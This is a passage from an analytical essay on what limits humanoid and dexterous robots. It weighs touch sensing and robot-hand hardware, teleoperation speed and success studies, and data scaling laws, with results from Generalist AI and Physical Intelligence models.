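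They might also find algorithms that learn more from each example. *The sample efficiency black hole* estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens by adulthood, nearly a million times fewer than a leading language model. It also points out that people can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm within hours. If automated researchers made robots a thousand times more efficient with data, which would close only a small part of that difference, Goldberg's 100,000 years would become 100. NVIDIA already has 114 years of human demonstrations, though they don't include force data.

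## The case that hardware is the limit: hands and touch

NVIDIA's million hours of human demonstrations show how people move but not what their fingers feel. In his September 2025 essay, Rodney Brooks argues that robots can't become dexterous without touch data, and that companies training humanoids on video and recorded motion are making an expensive mistake, no matter how much of that data they collect.

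Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* argues that today's robots couldn't do every job that people do, even if a superintelligent AI found the best possible learning algorithm for them. A program can't respond to a slip that the fingers don't detect, or grip harder than the motors allow.

### Brooks's argument about touch

Machine learning has transformed speech recognition, image recognition and language processing. Brooks argues that each success relied on earlier technology for capturing the right information. Telephone engineers had worked out which parts of a voice signal a listener needs, and speech recognizers start from sound processed in similar ways. Cameras preserve the layout of a scene, and the networks that transformed image recognition had a structure inspired by the visual cortex of cats and monkeys. Writing had already divided language into pieces that people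 could store and read elsewhere.

People can't record what a fingertip feels, send it to someone else and play it back, as they can with video. Brooks thinks human dexterity depends on touch, so he concludes that a network trained on video lacks information it needs, and that more video won't supply it.

His evidence for the importance of touch comes from physiology. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch, about 1,000 of them at the tip of each finger. Some respond to gentle pressure and others to stretching of the skin. One type detects the faint vibrations of an object beginning to slip. Muscles and tendons also have sensors for stretch and force.

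Brooks also describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, with her fingertips anesthetized, she repeatedly fails to pick up a match, then fumbles to turn it the right way round. She takes four times as long, even though she can still feel forces in the rest of her hand.

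The videos show only one person, who had no chance to get used to numb fingers, and she still lit the match in the end. They suggest that touch makes delicate work much faster and more reliable, but not that the work is impossible without it.

The claim that nobody can capture touch is weaker than it was in 2025. *Unified Visual-Tactile-Action Modeling from Human Demonstrations for Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes a robot policy trained partly on human demonstrations that include touch readings. Average success at turning a page, screwing in a light bulb and flipping a switch rose from 0% with no human demonstrations to 29% with 500 and 84% with 1,000. Part of that gain may come from having more examples. But when the researchers trained the policy without having it predict future touch readings, its average success on five tasks fell from 70% to 42%, so the touch data also seems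 to matter.

Brooks's argument is partly about data, since robots with good touch sensors could record the missing touch data. But he doesn't think sensors alone would be enough, because he suspects that people follow a plan and use touch to adjust it, which robots would have to learn to do. He also has a commercial interest in the question, because his company sells wheeled warehouse robots and has had to explain to investors why it doesn't build humanoids.

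### Human hands and robot hands

Engineers have built hands with jointed fingers for decades, but the two-fingered gripper of the mid-1960s is still the most common robot hand. The German company Schunk sells more than 1,000 varieties of it. According to Brooks, nobody had made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial work.

Older robot hands were weak. Inference Magazine quotes a limit of 4 kilograms for the five-fingered Shadow hand and 9 kilograms for NASA's Robonaut 2, while an average man can lift at least 20 kilograms with each hand. Two newer hands, Sharpa's SharpaWave and one from Honda, come much closer. The SharpaWave figures below come from Humanoid.Guide's *SharpaWave*, RoboticsTomorrow's *AI Robotmaker Sharpa Reaches Key Milestone With Mass Production* (2025) and the German technology site heise. The Honda figures come from Honda's *Multi-Fingered Hand*.

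| | Human hand | SharpaWave | Honda's hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent movements | About two dozen | 22 | 16 |
| Strength | Lifts 20 kg or more (average man) | More than 20 newtons at a fingertip | 50 newtons at a fingertip for up to 150 seconds |
| Touch | About 17,000 receptors | A camera and over 1,000 sensing points in each fingertip | 288 channels across fingers and palm, plus a force sensor in each fingertip |
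| Durability | Skin heals | Designed for more than a million grips | Has completed 450,000 test cycles |

In *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (2026), the software entrepreneur Steve Newman argues that robot hands can match people on one measure or another, but that none comes close on flexibility, sensitivity, strength and reliability together. Honda has shown its robot hand threading a needle and cutting with scissors, and some other robot hands have up to 27 degrees of freedom, more than a human hand. The SharpaWave is 208 millimeters long, close to the size of a large man's hand, but it weighs 1.3 kilograms, more than twice as much as a human hand, and costs $50,000.

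Durability is probably the largest gap. Ambi Robotics' sorting robots handle around 500 packages an hour, which would mean 10,000 grips in a 20-hour day. At that rate, a hand would reach 450,000 grips in 45 days and a million in 100 days. Honda's hand may last well beyond its test, but a company that pays $50,000 for a hand needs it to work for years.

### How touch sensors work

One common type of touch sensor has a small camera behind a soft gel pad. The camera records the dent when an object presses into the pad, and the movement of dots on the gel when the object drags sideways. These sensors capture very fine detail, but the camera needs room behind the gel, which makes the fingertip bulky.

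A magnetic sensor measures the movement of tiny magnets in the fingertip. The Shadow hand comes with these sensors in the thumb and index finger as standard, according to Shadow Robot's *Shadow Dexterous Hand* (2024), and buyers can add more. Each of these fingertips has 17 magnets, and a separate chip measures each magnet's field in three directions, so the sensor can register sideways forces as well as pressure. It takes 1,000 readings a second. However, 17 points give a coarse picture, and magnetic objects nearby can disturb the readings.

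Resistive sensors use a material whose electrical resistance changes under pressure. They can be thin and cheap, with hundreds of sensing points in one pad, but they usually measure only how hard something presses. Capacitive sensors have two conducting layers with a soft insulator between them. Their capacitance, or ability to store charge, is

C = εA/d

where A is the area of the layers, d is the gap between them and ε depends on the insulator. Pressing the layers 10% closer together raises C by about 11%, which a circuit can measure. Such sensors can detect a very light touch, but moisture and stray electric fields can also change the reading.

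### Why a good robot skin is hard to make

A robot can't tell from pressure alone whether its grip is secure. Suppose two fingers hold a 300-gram mug, which weighs about 3 newtons, so each finger has to support 1.5 newtons. Friction can supply at most μN per finger, where N is the finger's pressing force and μ measures how well the surfaces grip each other. If μ is 0.5, each finger must press with at least 3 newtons. If the mug is wet and μ drops to 0.25, each must press with at least 6 newtons.

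A robot that keeps pressing with 3 newtons will drop the wet mug, even though its pressure sensor gives the same reading as before. A sensor that also measures sideways force would show only 0.75 newtons on each finger, half of what the mug needs. In a July 2026 report, summarized in 赵's *野村谈人形机器人*, analysts at the bank Nomura say that point pressure sensors miss sideways force and slip, and that existing electronic skins measure sideways force poorly.

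The skin must also be soft enough to deform under a light touch but tough enough to survive sharp edges, dirt and constant rubbing. Its wires must cross joints that bend thousands of times a day. Newman says some companies have fitted thousands of sensors into a fingertip, but none has made them durable enough for heavy use.

Replaceable skin would help, but Yang, Tangri and colleagues (2026) found in *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras* that the baseline readings of their cheap resistive pads varied after replacement. A policy trained with one pad could therefore misread the next unless engineers corrected for the difference.

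### Motors, gears and tendons

A five-fingered hand may need more than 20 actuators, and small electric motors are weak for their weight. Halving every dimension of a motor, while keeping the current per square millimeter of wire the same, cuts its weight to one-eighth but its turning force to one-sixteenth, so each kilogram of motor produces half as much turning force. More current recovers some of the loss but also produces more heat, which a small finger can't easily shed.

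Gears can make up for a weak motor. A ratio of 100 to 1 multiplies the motor's turning force by almost 100, after friction losses. But it also makes the motor's spinning part 10,000 times harder to accelerate by pushing on the fingertip, because this effect grows with the square of the ratio. The finger then yields less when it hits something, and the motor's current becomes a poorer guide to the contact force. The hand therefore loses much of what made Kim's low-geared actuators so useful in robot legs. Tiny gear teeth also break more easily.

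Most of the muscles that power a strong human grip are in the forearm, connected to the fingers by tendons. Many robot hands copy this with motors in the forearm that pull on cables. This leaves more room in the fingers, but the cables stretch and wear, and they have to pass through a moving wrist. *Humanoid hand*, from the chip maker Analog Devices, explains that sensors, wiring and computing have to share the remaining space, where the heat they generate also has to be managed.

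A hand's size also affects how useful training data is. Nomura's analysts note that a robot hand close to human size can copy recordings of people more accurately, but has less room for sensors. They found only one Chinese manufacturer whose hand was truly human-sized, and even the leading hand of that size had only about 80 pressure-sensing points.

### What humanoid builders say about hands

In October 2025, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told investors that the hand and forearm of the company's Optimus humanoid were incredibly difficult to engineer, Teslarati reported. A year later, the hand was still the main hardware problem. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* that Musk said the fingers have to be soft enough for delicate objects but survive constant wear without being able to heal. An Optimus engineer added that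 the robot's custom gears still raised concerns about reliability.

Tangermann (2026) reports in *Tesla Reportedly Can't Get the Hands to Work on Its Optimus Robot* that Tesla has also had trouble assembling the hands reliably, and is developing a touch-sensing glove that can be replaced when it wears out. The replaceable glove suggests that Tesla does not have a touch-sensing skin that lasts.

Boston Dynamics gave the latest Atlas hand three fingers and a thumb. Alberto Rodriguez, the company's director of robot behavior, called hands "a ruthless design trade-off" in an IEEE Spectrum interview quoted in *How Atlas’ Four Finger Robot Hand Gets Superhuman Grip and Control* (Lee, 2026). He said many current designs sacrifice reliability and ease of manufacture.

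These companies have good reason to know where their hands fail, but none of this shows that hands are the only obstacle. Musk also listed AI among Optimus's unsolved problems, and Tangermann reports that the robots take days to learn basic tasks despite hundreds of thousands of hours of training data. Nomura's analysts expect the timing of humanoids' commercial usefulness to depend on better hands, with wide use in homes only after 2030. But they name data as the key bottleneck.

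### Delicate work without touch

One reply to Brooks is that since around 2000, surgeons have operated through remotely controlled instruments, mostly without feeling how hard the tips press. They learn to judge the force by watching tissue stretch and thread tighten. Most people with artificial hands also get no sensation from the fingers, but many can cook and dress themselves by watching what they do.

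Both examples show that a skilled controller can make up for a good deal of missing touch. However, surgeons train for years and use instruments designed for the job, and people with artificial hands often work slowly and still feel some of the load where the device meets the arm. To match them, a robot would need software that handles poor feedback as well as a human brain does.

Robots using only cameras have also done jobs that seemed to require touch, such as Physical Intelligence's key and peanut butter tasks. Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) set harder tests in *ContactBench 1.0*, using robots with a two-fingered gripper and a wrist camera. They trained each policy on 100 demonstrations per task and gave it 30 trials. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 model, which received no touch readings, opened a door by its knob every time. It tightened a screw with an Allen key 17 times and separated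 one utensil from a crowded bin 16 times. But it plugged in a charger only 6 times, and in 40% of the charger trials it pushed with more than 40 newtons, the weight of about four kilograms.

The people who recorded the demonstrations did these tasks with a hand-held gripper, seeing only the view from its wrist camera, so the tasks don't require jointed fingers. But they could feel contact through the whole gripper, and used this to search for the holes in the socket. The policies that relied on cameras never learned to search this way. A two-fingered gripper is also poorly suited to some other skills, such as picking up several screws at once or turning a key around in the hand.

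### The same policy with and without touch

Yang and colleagues at the Toyota Research Institute compared touch sensors with a wrist camera. They trained the same small network on the same demonstrations, about 200 per task, and changed only its sensor inputs. Every version also had cameras that viewed the scene from positions off the wrist. The touch sensors were two cheap pads with 512 sensing points each. They tested each version 60 times on each task.

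| Task | Neither | Wrist camera | Touch | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a marker out of an opaque bag | 21.7% | 50.0% | 81.7% | 71.7% |
| Inserting a plug | 15.0% | 33.3% | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| Wiping a whiteboard | 21.7% | 46.7% | 71.7% | 65.0% |

Averaged over the three tasks, a wrist camera raised success by 24 percentage points, about half the 47-point gain from touch. This partly supports the reply to Brooks. Having both was no better overall than having touch alone. Touch made no difference to placing a rigid block, where the cameras could see almost everything that mattered.

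This is the best evidence here that hardware matters, because the data and the algorithm stayed the same. The network was small, though, and Yang and colleagues trained each version only once, so luck in training may explain some of the differences. The pads had far fewer sensing points than a human hand has receptors, so robots can evidently gain a lot from touch even when it falls far short of the human sense.

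Results in other experiments ranged from a huge improvement to a decline. *Dex-X* (2026) and *Motus2* (2026) tested physical robots, while *Evo-DexBench* (2026) compared a policy with and without touch on 30 tasks, including pressing buttons and turning knobs. In *GPT-6-Astra Understands Touch and Outperform Vision-Tactile-Language-Action Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's general-purpose model steered a simulated robot using written advice it had drawn from expert demonstrations. Xiang and colleagues compared π0.5 with FTP-1, a version with touch that was trained on data from many touch sensors.

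| Experiment | Task | Without touch | With touch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Inserting a tube into a hole, in simulation | 31% | 99% |
| *Dex-X* | Picking up a cube | 37% | 93% |
| *Motus2* | Pulling out a paper cup and tearing paper | 60% | 72.5% |
| *Evo-DexBench* | Five turning tasks | 40% | 44.4% |
| *Evo-DexBench* | Five button tasks | 35% | 37.2% |
| Xiang and colleagues | Nut, Allen key, charger and doorknob | 56% | 42% |

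The decline came mostly from the Allen key, where success fell from 17 of 30 trials to 3. The policy with touch tended to stop early when the key slipped in the gripper, apparently treating the slip as a sign that the screw was tight. In other cases, the back of a finger hit something and the sensor didn't register it because it covered only the inner fingertip. The policies also failed to learn the searching movements that people had made by feel, although the touch readings were in the training data. Sensors covering more of the finger would fix the second problem, but the other two are failures of learning.

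Touch helped more when the task changed in a way the camera couldn't see. Xiang and colleagues replaced a doorknob that had to turn 60 degrees with an identical-looking one that had to turn 80. The policies without touch almost always failed, and so did FTP-1. Another policy with touch, which used its readings to correct its movements as it went, turned the knob further and succeeded 53% of the time. All four policies failed every time with a knob five millimeters narrower, because they opened the gripper to the width they had learned and never grasped the knob.

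GPT-6 Astra's result supports the same conclusion. Without touch, the model kept pressing the tube down and trying again, but with touch, it changed the tube's angle and position until the tube went in. The sensor was simulated, so it didn't wear out or give faulty readings, and a physical robot would probably gain less. But the comparison suggests that a touch sensor is much more useful to a system that can interpret its readings.

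Touch readings collected during training may help even robots that have no touch sensors when they are put to work. *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) describes a policy that learns from touch readings during training and then relies on cameras alone. It succeeded 77.5% of the time on average across four simulated tasks. If the method also works well on physical robots, companies could put fragile sensors only on the equipment that collects their training data, and durability would matter much less. Cameras would still be a poor substitute for touch where the hand blocks the view.

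## What people can do with today's robots by remote control

When a robot's policy fails to insert a plug, the cause could be the fingers, the sensors, the neural network or its training. One way to narrow this down is to have a person operate the same robot by remote control. If a skilled operator succeeds, the hardware is good enough for that task, and the problem is in the policy or its training data.

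Tedrake told Quanta Magazine that people who blame the hardware are "making excuses", because today's robots are "incredibly capable" when a human controls them.

In a comment on Inference Magazine's article about the limits of robot hardware, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that advanced AIs could pilot robots directly. He says that people get fairly good at steering an unfamiliar robot after hours of practice, not years, and he expects AIs to be substantially better at this than people after an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. Robotics would then be no harder than teleoperation. The article instead imagines AIs doing research on robot algorithms.

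The claim that AIs would be better than people at steering robots is close to a definition, since Byrnes says that if they weren't substantially better, it "was not a true intelligence explosion". But an AI could be a superhuman researcher and still be bad at steering robots. Current models are uneven in this way. They can prove famous conjectures, but in Anthropic's experiments they did far worse when controlling a robot arm directly than when working through a vision-language-action model (VLA).

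*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) argues that this gap would close, because an AI that could do every remote job would already have mastered real-time control and spatial reasoning. Binder also points out that people have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and later to build underwater structures and perform surgery. This is skilled work, but most of the machines were specialized and their operators highly trained. Byrnes, who says he isn't an expert on the hardware, gives as one example a video he remembers of a remote-controlled robot cleaning a messy house.

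### How much slower people are when they work through a robot

The most useful measurements come from *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), which compared bare hands with four ways of steering a pair of robot arms. The ten tasks included folding a towel, uncapping a pen, pouring water and scooping rice, with 40 trials of each. The times below add up the average times for a successful attempt at each task.

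| Method | Time for all ten tasks | Compared with bare hands | Successes in 400 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare hands | 2 min 17 s | 1 | 397 |
| Virtual-reality controllers | 24 min 25 s | 10.7 times as long | 309 |
| Copies of the robot's arms (GELLO) | 18 min 10 s | 8.0 times | 328 |
| Copies that also transmit force (FACTR) | 16 min 30 s | 7.2 times | 360 |
| Copies with learned guidance | 14 min 4 s | 6.2 times | 394 |

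The guidance comes from a network trained on recordings of successful and failed attempts. When the network predicts that a command is likely to lead to failure, the control arms push gently against the operator's hands. Failures fell from 40 with FACTR to 6 with guidance, so most of the operators' mistakes didn't come from the limits of the robot's arms. Speed improved much less. The totals are more trustworthy than the times for single tasks, some of which look odd, such as the 19 seconds reported for people picking up a spoon with their own hands.

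Part of the slowdown comes from replacing fingers with a gripper. Chi, Xu and colleagues, including Tedrake, measured this with the hand-held UMI gripper in *Universal Manipulation Interface* (2024). People arranging cups with the gripper worked at 48% of bare-hand speed. When they instead steered a robot with a 3D mouse, a knob that moves in every direction, they took more than three times as long as with the hand-held gripper, which put them below 16% of bare-hand speed. The gripper's weight, 780 grams, explains some of the slowdown between bare hands and the hand-held gripper.

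Gloves slow people down much less than teleoperation does because they leave the fingers free. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *DexViTac* 13.1 seconds per demonstration with bare hands, 14.5 seconds with gloves full of sensors and 112.3 seconds by teleoperation.

Better controls can reduce how much output people lose when they work through a robot. *FOMI* (2026) describes a device that a person can use either as a hand-held gripper or to steer a robot. In ten minutes, three operators averaged 17.8 successful demonstrations with the gripper and about half as many, 8.4, with the robot. Steering a whole humanoid was harder. In *HuMI* (2026), experienced users recorded 60 valid demonstrations of drawing a sword from its sheath in 15 minutes with portable equipment, but only 18 by steering a humanoid.

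### Losses caused by the controls

In *GELLO*, Wu, Shentu and colleagues (2023) had 12 beginners steer the same two robot arms with three devices. After five minutes of practice on each device, the beginners tried five tasks, such as folding a towel and plugging in a USB cable. They succeeded 92% of the time with miniature copies of the arms, 72% with virtual-reality controllers and 63% with 3D mice. For the USB cable, the rates were 83%, 50% and 58%. A researcher who had tested only the 3D mice would therefore have underestimated what the arms could do. The result supports Byrnes's claim that people learn to steer robots quickly, at least for short tasks.

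Distance also makes robots harder to control. In *DEX-Mouse* (2026), people did better with a robot hand attached to them than with one they steered remotely, especially at putting a peg in a hole. Remote operators probably did worse because they had to translate mentally between their own position and the robot's.

Most operators also can't feel what the robot touches. In *ViHaTeleop* (2026), nine people steered robots with and without feedback they could feel. The feedback raised success on all six tasks, by 2.2 to 15.6 percentage points. With it, people moved an egg 13% faster but took 40% longer to pass an object from one hand to the other. Sight alone is still enough for many simple grasps. An operator in *Design, Control, and Teleoperation of a Dexterous Robotic Hand* (2026) succeeded at least 80% of the time with each of ten grasps. But a grasp counted as a success if the object stayed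 put when the hand rotated 90 degrees, which is much easier than using a tool.

Delay matters most in fast tasks. An egg dropped from one meter falls for about 0.45 seconds. If an operator takes 0.2 seconds to react and the connection adds 0.15 seconds, the robot has about 0.1 seconds left to move its hand. A policy running on the robot avoids the connection delay and can use every sensor directly.

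For these reasons, a robot can be capable of more than an operator's success rate suggests. *FingerViP* (2026) treats that rate as an approximate upper limit. Its operators averaged 96.5% over four tasks, but some of their failures came from unstable hand tracking and network problems. In Chi and colleagues' tossing task, the operator's result was far below what the robot arm could do. An operator using a 3D mouse didn't manage one successful toss in 15 minutes. With the hand-held gripper, people tossed objects at 64% of bare-hand speed, and a policy trained on recordings from the gripper could then toss objects with the arm.

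Remote control can shorten the distance an instrument travels, although the task may take longer. *A Controlled Comparison of Manual and Teleoperated Intraocular Instrument Motion* (2026) compares moving an instrument used inside the eye by hand and by teleoperation. On the fourth attempt, the median time was 37 seconds by hand and 111 seconds by teleoperation, but the instrument's tip traveled 79 millimeters by hand and 63 by teleoperation. Operators made about 3.5 times as many separate movements when teleoperating. The difference in time shrank by about 27 seconds with each attempt, so lack of practice probably caused much of the slowness, though four attempts are too few to show where the difference would level off.

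### Tasks that operators fail or do very slowly

Household humanoids look much less capable in independent tests than Tedrake's remark might suggest. In October 2025, Wall Street Journal reporter Joanna Stern tried NEO, a $20,000 humanoid sold by 1X, while a company employee steered it with a headset. NEO took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water from a refrigerator and five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher, according to DroneXL (2025). Daring Fireball's *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo, a Humanoid ‘Robot’ Housekeeper* (2025) quotes her report that NEO took two minutes to fold a shirt and nearly fell over while closing the dishwasher. A better headset might have made NEO faster, but the near fall may reflect a problem with its body or balance software. NEO also can't pick up very heavy, hot or sharp things, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators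 to Help with Chores*.

Tight fits are difficult even for arms bolted to a table. In *DexTeleop-0* (2026), beginners using one control method picked up a peg every time but got it into the hole in 52% of attempts, compared with 64% using another method. They completed a two-handed task with a tube 72% of the time. In *MimicTouch* (2023), people doing a task that depends heavily on touch produced 104 usable demonstrations an hour with their own fingers (83% success rate) and 19 an hour when they controlled a robot with a 3D mouse (38.5%). The comparison doesn't show why they did worse with the robot, because the hand, the controls and the sense of touch all changed at once.

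### Durability and endurance

A successful demonstration can also make a robot look better than it is. Eric Jang, then working on robots at Google, wrote in *Robots Must Be Ephemeralized* (2021) that five-fingered hands and four-legged robots could run only a few hundred trials before they started to wear down or break. Newer hands last far longer, as Honda's 450,000 test cycles show, but teleoperation studies rarely run long enough to test durability. Zhou and colleagues took two-minute breaks between sets of 40 trials to keep operators from tiring and equipment from overheating. A robot that needed such breaks could pass the teleoperation test and still be poorly suited to warehouse work.

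Such demonstrations also tend to involve light household and tabletop work, so they provide little evidence about digging, hauling or using power tools, which put much larger forces on motors and joints.

### Why so few remote-controlled robots are at work

Some companies hire people in low-wage countries to steer robots remotely. HeraldNet's *Robots are coming, but with humans at the controls* describes a team in the Philippines, mostly gamers, who make beds and do laundry through a household robot called Alfie. But such jobs are rare. Skeptics take this as evidence that robots' bodies aren't good enough, because one would expect more companies to hire remote operators if they were.

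Teleoperation is probably rare in large part because it is slow. With FACTR, an operator needs about 7.2 hours to do what a person could do by hand in one hour. If a local worker earns $20 an hour, the remote operator would have to cost less than $2.80 an hour to be cheaper, even if the robot were free. The rarity of teleoperation is therefore good evidence that it is usually an expensive way to do a job, but only weak evidence about whether a robot can do the job.

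An AI operator would change this calculation because it wouldn't need a wage. At the same speed, a robot working 20 hours a day would do about 2.8 hours of human work, worth $56. A robot that cost as much as NEO would earn back its price in about a year, not counting computing, electricity and repairs. This gives some support to Byrnes's view that cheap AI with an ordinary person's skill at the controls would make robots very profitable. But the estimate assumes that the robot would last the year and that a cheap humanoid could work as fast as Zhou and colleagues' robot arms.

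### Sorting tasks by who can do them

Understanding AI lists tasks that most adults find easy but robots' own policies couldn't do in early 2026, including making a bed, hammering a nail and catching an egg without breaking it. Comparing these tasks with what operators can do helps identify what limits robots. The comparison in the table is rough because the operator and the policy often used different robots.

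| Task | Bare hands | Operator | Policy | What this implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a T-shirt | Yes | Yes, slowly | Yes, slowly | The body is good enough; speed and transfer remain |
| Making a bed | Yes | Yes | Not in early 2026 | The policy or its data is the limit |
| Tossing an object | Yes | No, with a 3D mouse | Yes | The controls were the limit |
| Inserting a peg or plug | Yes | 50% to 83% of the time for beginners, depending on the controls | 6 times in 30 with a charger | The controls, touch and the policy could all be to blame |
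| Lifting something very heavy with NEO | Yes | No | No | The body is probably the limit, unless 1X restricts it for safety |

Bed-making fits Byrnes and Tedrake's argument best, and many other household chores probably fit it too, but the argument doesn't establish that software is the bottleneck for these tasks. An operator has a lifetime of experience with how objects behave and can often guess a force from how something bends. A policy without that experience may gain more from a sensor than a person would. Cheap touch pads greatly helped the Toyota Research Institute's small network. Good enough software might have managed without them, but the pads were available immediately.

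## Whether robots keep improving as training data grows

People can already do chores such as making a bed by controlling a robot remotely. Those who think a lack of data limits progress expect more recordings of such chores to produce a good enough policy. Others think the limit is algorithms, and expect each new batch of recordings to help less than the last until researchers find a better way to learn from them.

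Researchers study this with *scaling laws*, formulas that predict how much a model improves as its data, size or computing power grows. Most are power laws. For data, the formula is

error = a · D^(−b)

where D is the amount of training data, a sets the overall level of error, and b determines how fast the error falls. In language models, some trends of this kind hold across more than seven orders of magnitude, according to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey.

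A robot can keep improving as its training data grows, but too slowly to be useful. Suppose its error is proportional to D^(−b), where D is the amount of training data. If b is 0.2, doubling the data multiplies the error by 2^(−0.2), or about 0.87, a cut of only 13%. Halving the error takes 2^(1/0.2) = 32 times the data, and halving it again takes 1,024 times the original amount. If b is 0.5, the same two steps take only 4 and 16 times the original amount.

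Error can also level off above zero as the amount of training data, D, grows. The formula error = a · D^(−b) + c allows for this, where c is the error that more data of the same kind would not remove. For a robot without touch sensors, c might include slips that its cameras can't see. While the error is still far above c, the curve is nearly the same with or without c, so a good fit to the formula without c doesn't rule out a hardware limit later.

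### From smaller errors to finished tasks

The error in these formulas is usually the average difference between a policy's movements and the recorded ones. A robot folding a shirt spends much of its time moving through empty air, where being five millimeters off is harmless. Its success depends on the few instants when its fingers close on the cloth, which barely affect the average. Small errors also add up, because each one leaves the robot slightly outside the situations in its recordings.

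A robot's success rate on a whole task can also rise much faster than its error rate per step falls. Suppose a task has 100 steps and the robot must get all of them right. If it has a 5% chance of failing each step, it finishes the task 0.6% of the time. Halving the failure rate per step raises that to 8%, halving it again to 28%, and a third halving to 53%. A robot can therefore improve steadily before its success rate rises much, so a low success rate doesn't prove that data has stopped helping.

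In practice, lower prediction error often goes with a higher success rate. *RoboJEPA* (2026) compares world models with 22 million to 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. The models' prediction error was a strong predictor of how often a robot succeeded at simulated planning tasks.

### More places or more recordings

Lin and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of scaling in robots in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*. A policy's performance in new places and with new objects improved approximately as a power law in the number of places and objects in its training data. When they kept those numbers fixed and added demonstrations, they found no clear power law. They predicted that a robot would need 1,191 combinations of place and object to score 0.99 out of 1 at arranging a computer mouse in unfamiliar surroundings. However, they had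 only six data points, too few to estimate a floor like c, so the prediction assumes there isn't one.

*π0.5* (2025) describes how Physical Intelligence tested the effect of more varied training data while keeping the amount of data the same. The company trained versions of the model on recordings from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, giving each version the same number of distinct examples. It then tested how well they could put away dishes, laundry and small items and make a bed in mock homes that were new to the robot. Average performance generally rose with the number of locations, and the 104-location version did about as well as one that had trained in the test homes. The scores gave partial credit, so they don't show that the robot could make a whole bed reliably.

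Data from the 104 locations wasn't enough by itself. The mobile robots recorded only about 400 hours, and performance dropped considerably when the company left out data from other kinds of robot. Leaving out images and text from the web made no significant difference to performance on household tasks, but it made the robot worse at following instructions about kinds of objects it had never handled.

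More varied training data may improve a robot's precision less than its performance in new conditions. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) treats the two as largely independent directions for scaling. For example, a robot trained in a thousand kitchens could still miss the socket when plugging in a kettle.

### Generalist's 270,000 hours

Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (November 2025) reports the largest experiments, on a family of models trained on 270,000 hours of recordings. The company pretrained models on different amounts of this data, then trained each one further on 16 sets of tasks. More pretraining data lowered the prediction error on all 16 sets, and the error followed a power law. In blind comparisons on physical robots, more pretraining data also raised success rates, even with only 5.6 hours of task-specific data.

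Models with 1 billion parameters stopped improving as training continued, while those with 6 billion and 7 billion kept improving. So a plateau may only mean that the model is too small.

Generalist claims in a heading of its post that "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data". Its argument is about supply, since it was collecting more than 10,000 new hours a week. But if errors still fall predictably as data grows, adding data still helps. At 10,000 hours a week, doubling the dataset would take about six months. With an exponent of 0.2, halving the error would take 16 years, unless collection sped up, as Generalist says it is doing.

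Another group found a similar trend with less data. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) reports that success rates rose consistently as the pretraining data grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours, recorded on nine kinds of robot. Generalist's result is therefore less likely to depend on something peculiar to its data, but no outside group appears to have repeated the experiment at Generalist's scale.

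### From 64% to 99%

Generalist's next model, GEN-1, came out in April 2026. It trained on more than 500,000 hours of recordings of people, then needed about an hour of robot data for each task. The company's averages of 19%, 64% and 99% match the three tasks for which it gives separate figures.

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing a robot vacuum | 2% | 50% | 99% |
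| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

The first two columns compare GEN-0 with and without pretraining, so the 45-point gain is good evidence that pretraining on large amounts of data helps. The gain from GEN-0 to GEN-1 is harder to explain because Generalist AI changed several things at once. It used more data and computing power, improved its pretraining, and added reinforcement learning, human guidance and new ways of running the model.

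More data probably explains only a small part of that second gain. The dataset less than doubled, which would cut the error by about 12% if b were 0.2. In the 100-step example, that cut would raise success from 64% to only 67%. If b were 0.5, success would still reach only 72%. GEN-1's speed also suggests that more data wasn't the main cause. The model folds a box in 12.1 seconds, compared with about 34 for GEN-0, and can work faster than the people who demonstrated the task. Generalist attributes this speed partly to learning from experience, and copying the demonstrations alone would be unlikely to produce it.

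In August 2026 Generalist AI reported in *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* that a successor model, GEN-1.5, could learn a task from a single example. Engineers put one recording of the task, 3 to 12 seconds long, into the model's short-term memory, and the robot attempted the task without further training. It succeeded 59% of the time on average across ten simple tasks, such as opening jars and taking money out of a wallet. After ten small training updates on five minutes of data per task, the average was 83%.

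This is a big reduction in the data needed for each new task, although the tasks were short. Generalist had been training the model for more than eight months and saw no plateau. But it also changed the model's architecture and algorithms during that time, so the steady improvement doesn't measure the effect of data alone.

### When extra recordings make a policy worse

Physical Intelligence has a better experiment for separating the effects of data and method. Its robots learn partly from their own practice. In November 2025 the company introduced π*0.6, which used reinforcement learning to perform physical tasks faster and more successfully. Its π0.7 model, from April 2026, learns from recordings of earlier models performing tasks, including their failures.

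Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) explain in *π0.7* that simply copying a mixture of good and bad recordings would teach a robot to average good and bad technique. They therefore labeled each recording with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5, and any mistakes. When the robot is working, they give it the labels for fast, top-quality, error-free work.

To test the labels, they ranked recordings of people folding T-shirts and shorts by quality and speed. They trained models on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of the recordings and on all of them, each time with and without labels. Without labels, adding lower-quality recordings could make the robot perform worse. With labels, performance kept improving as the dataset grew, even though its average quality fell.

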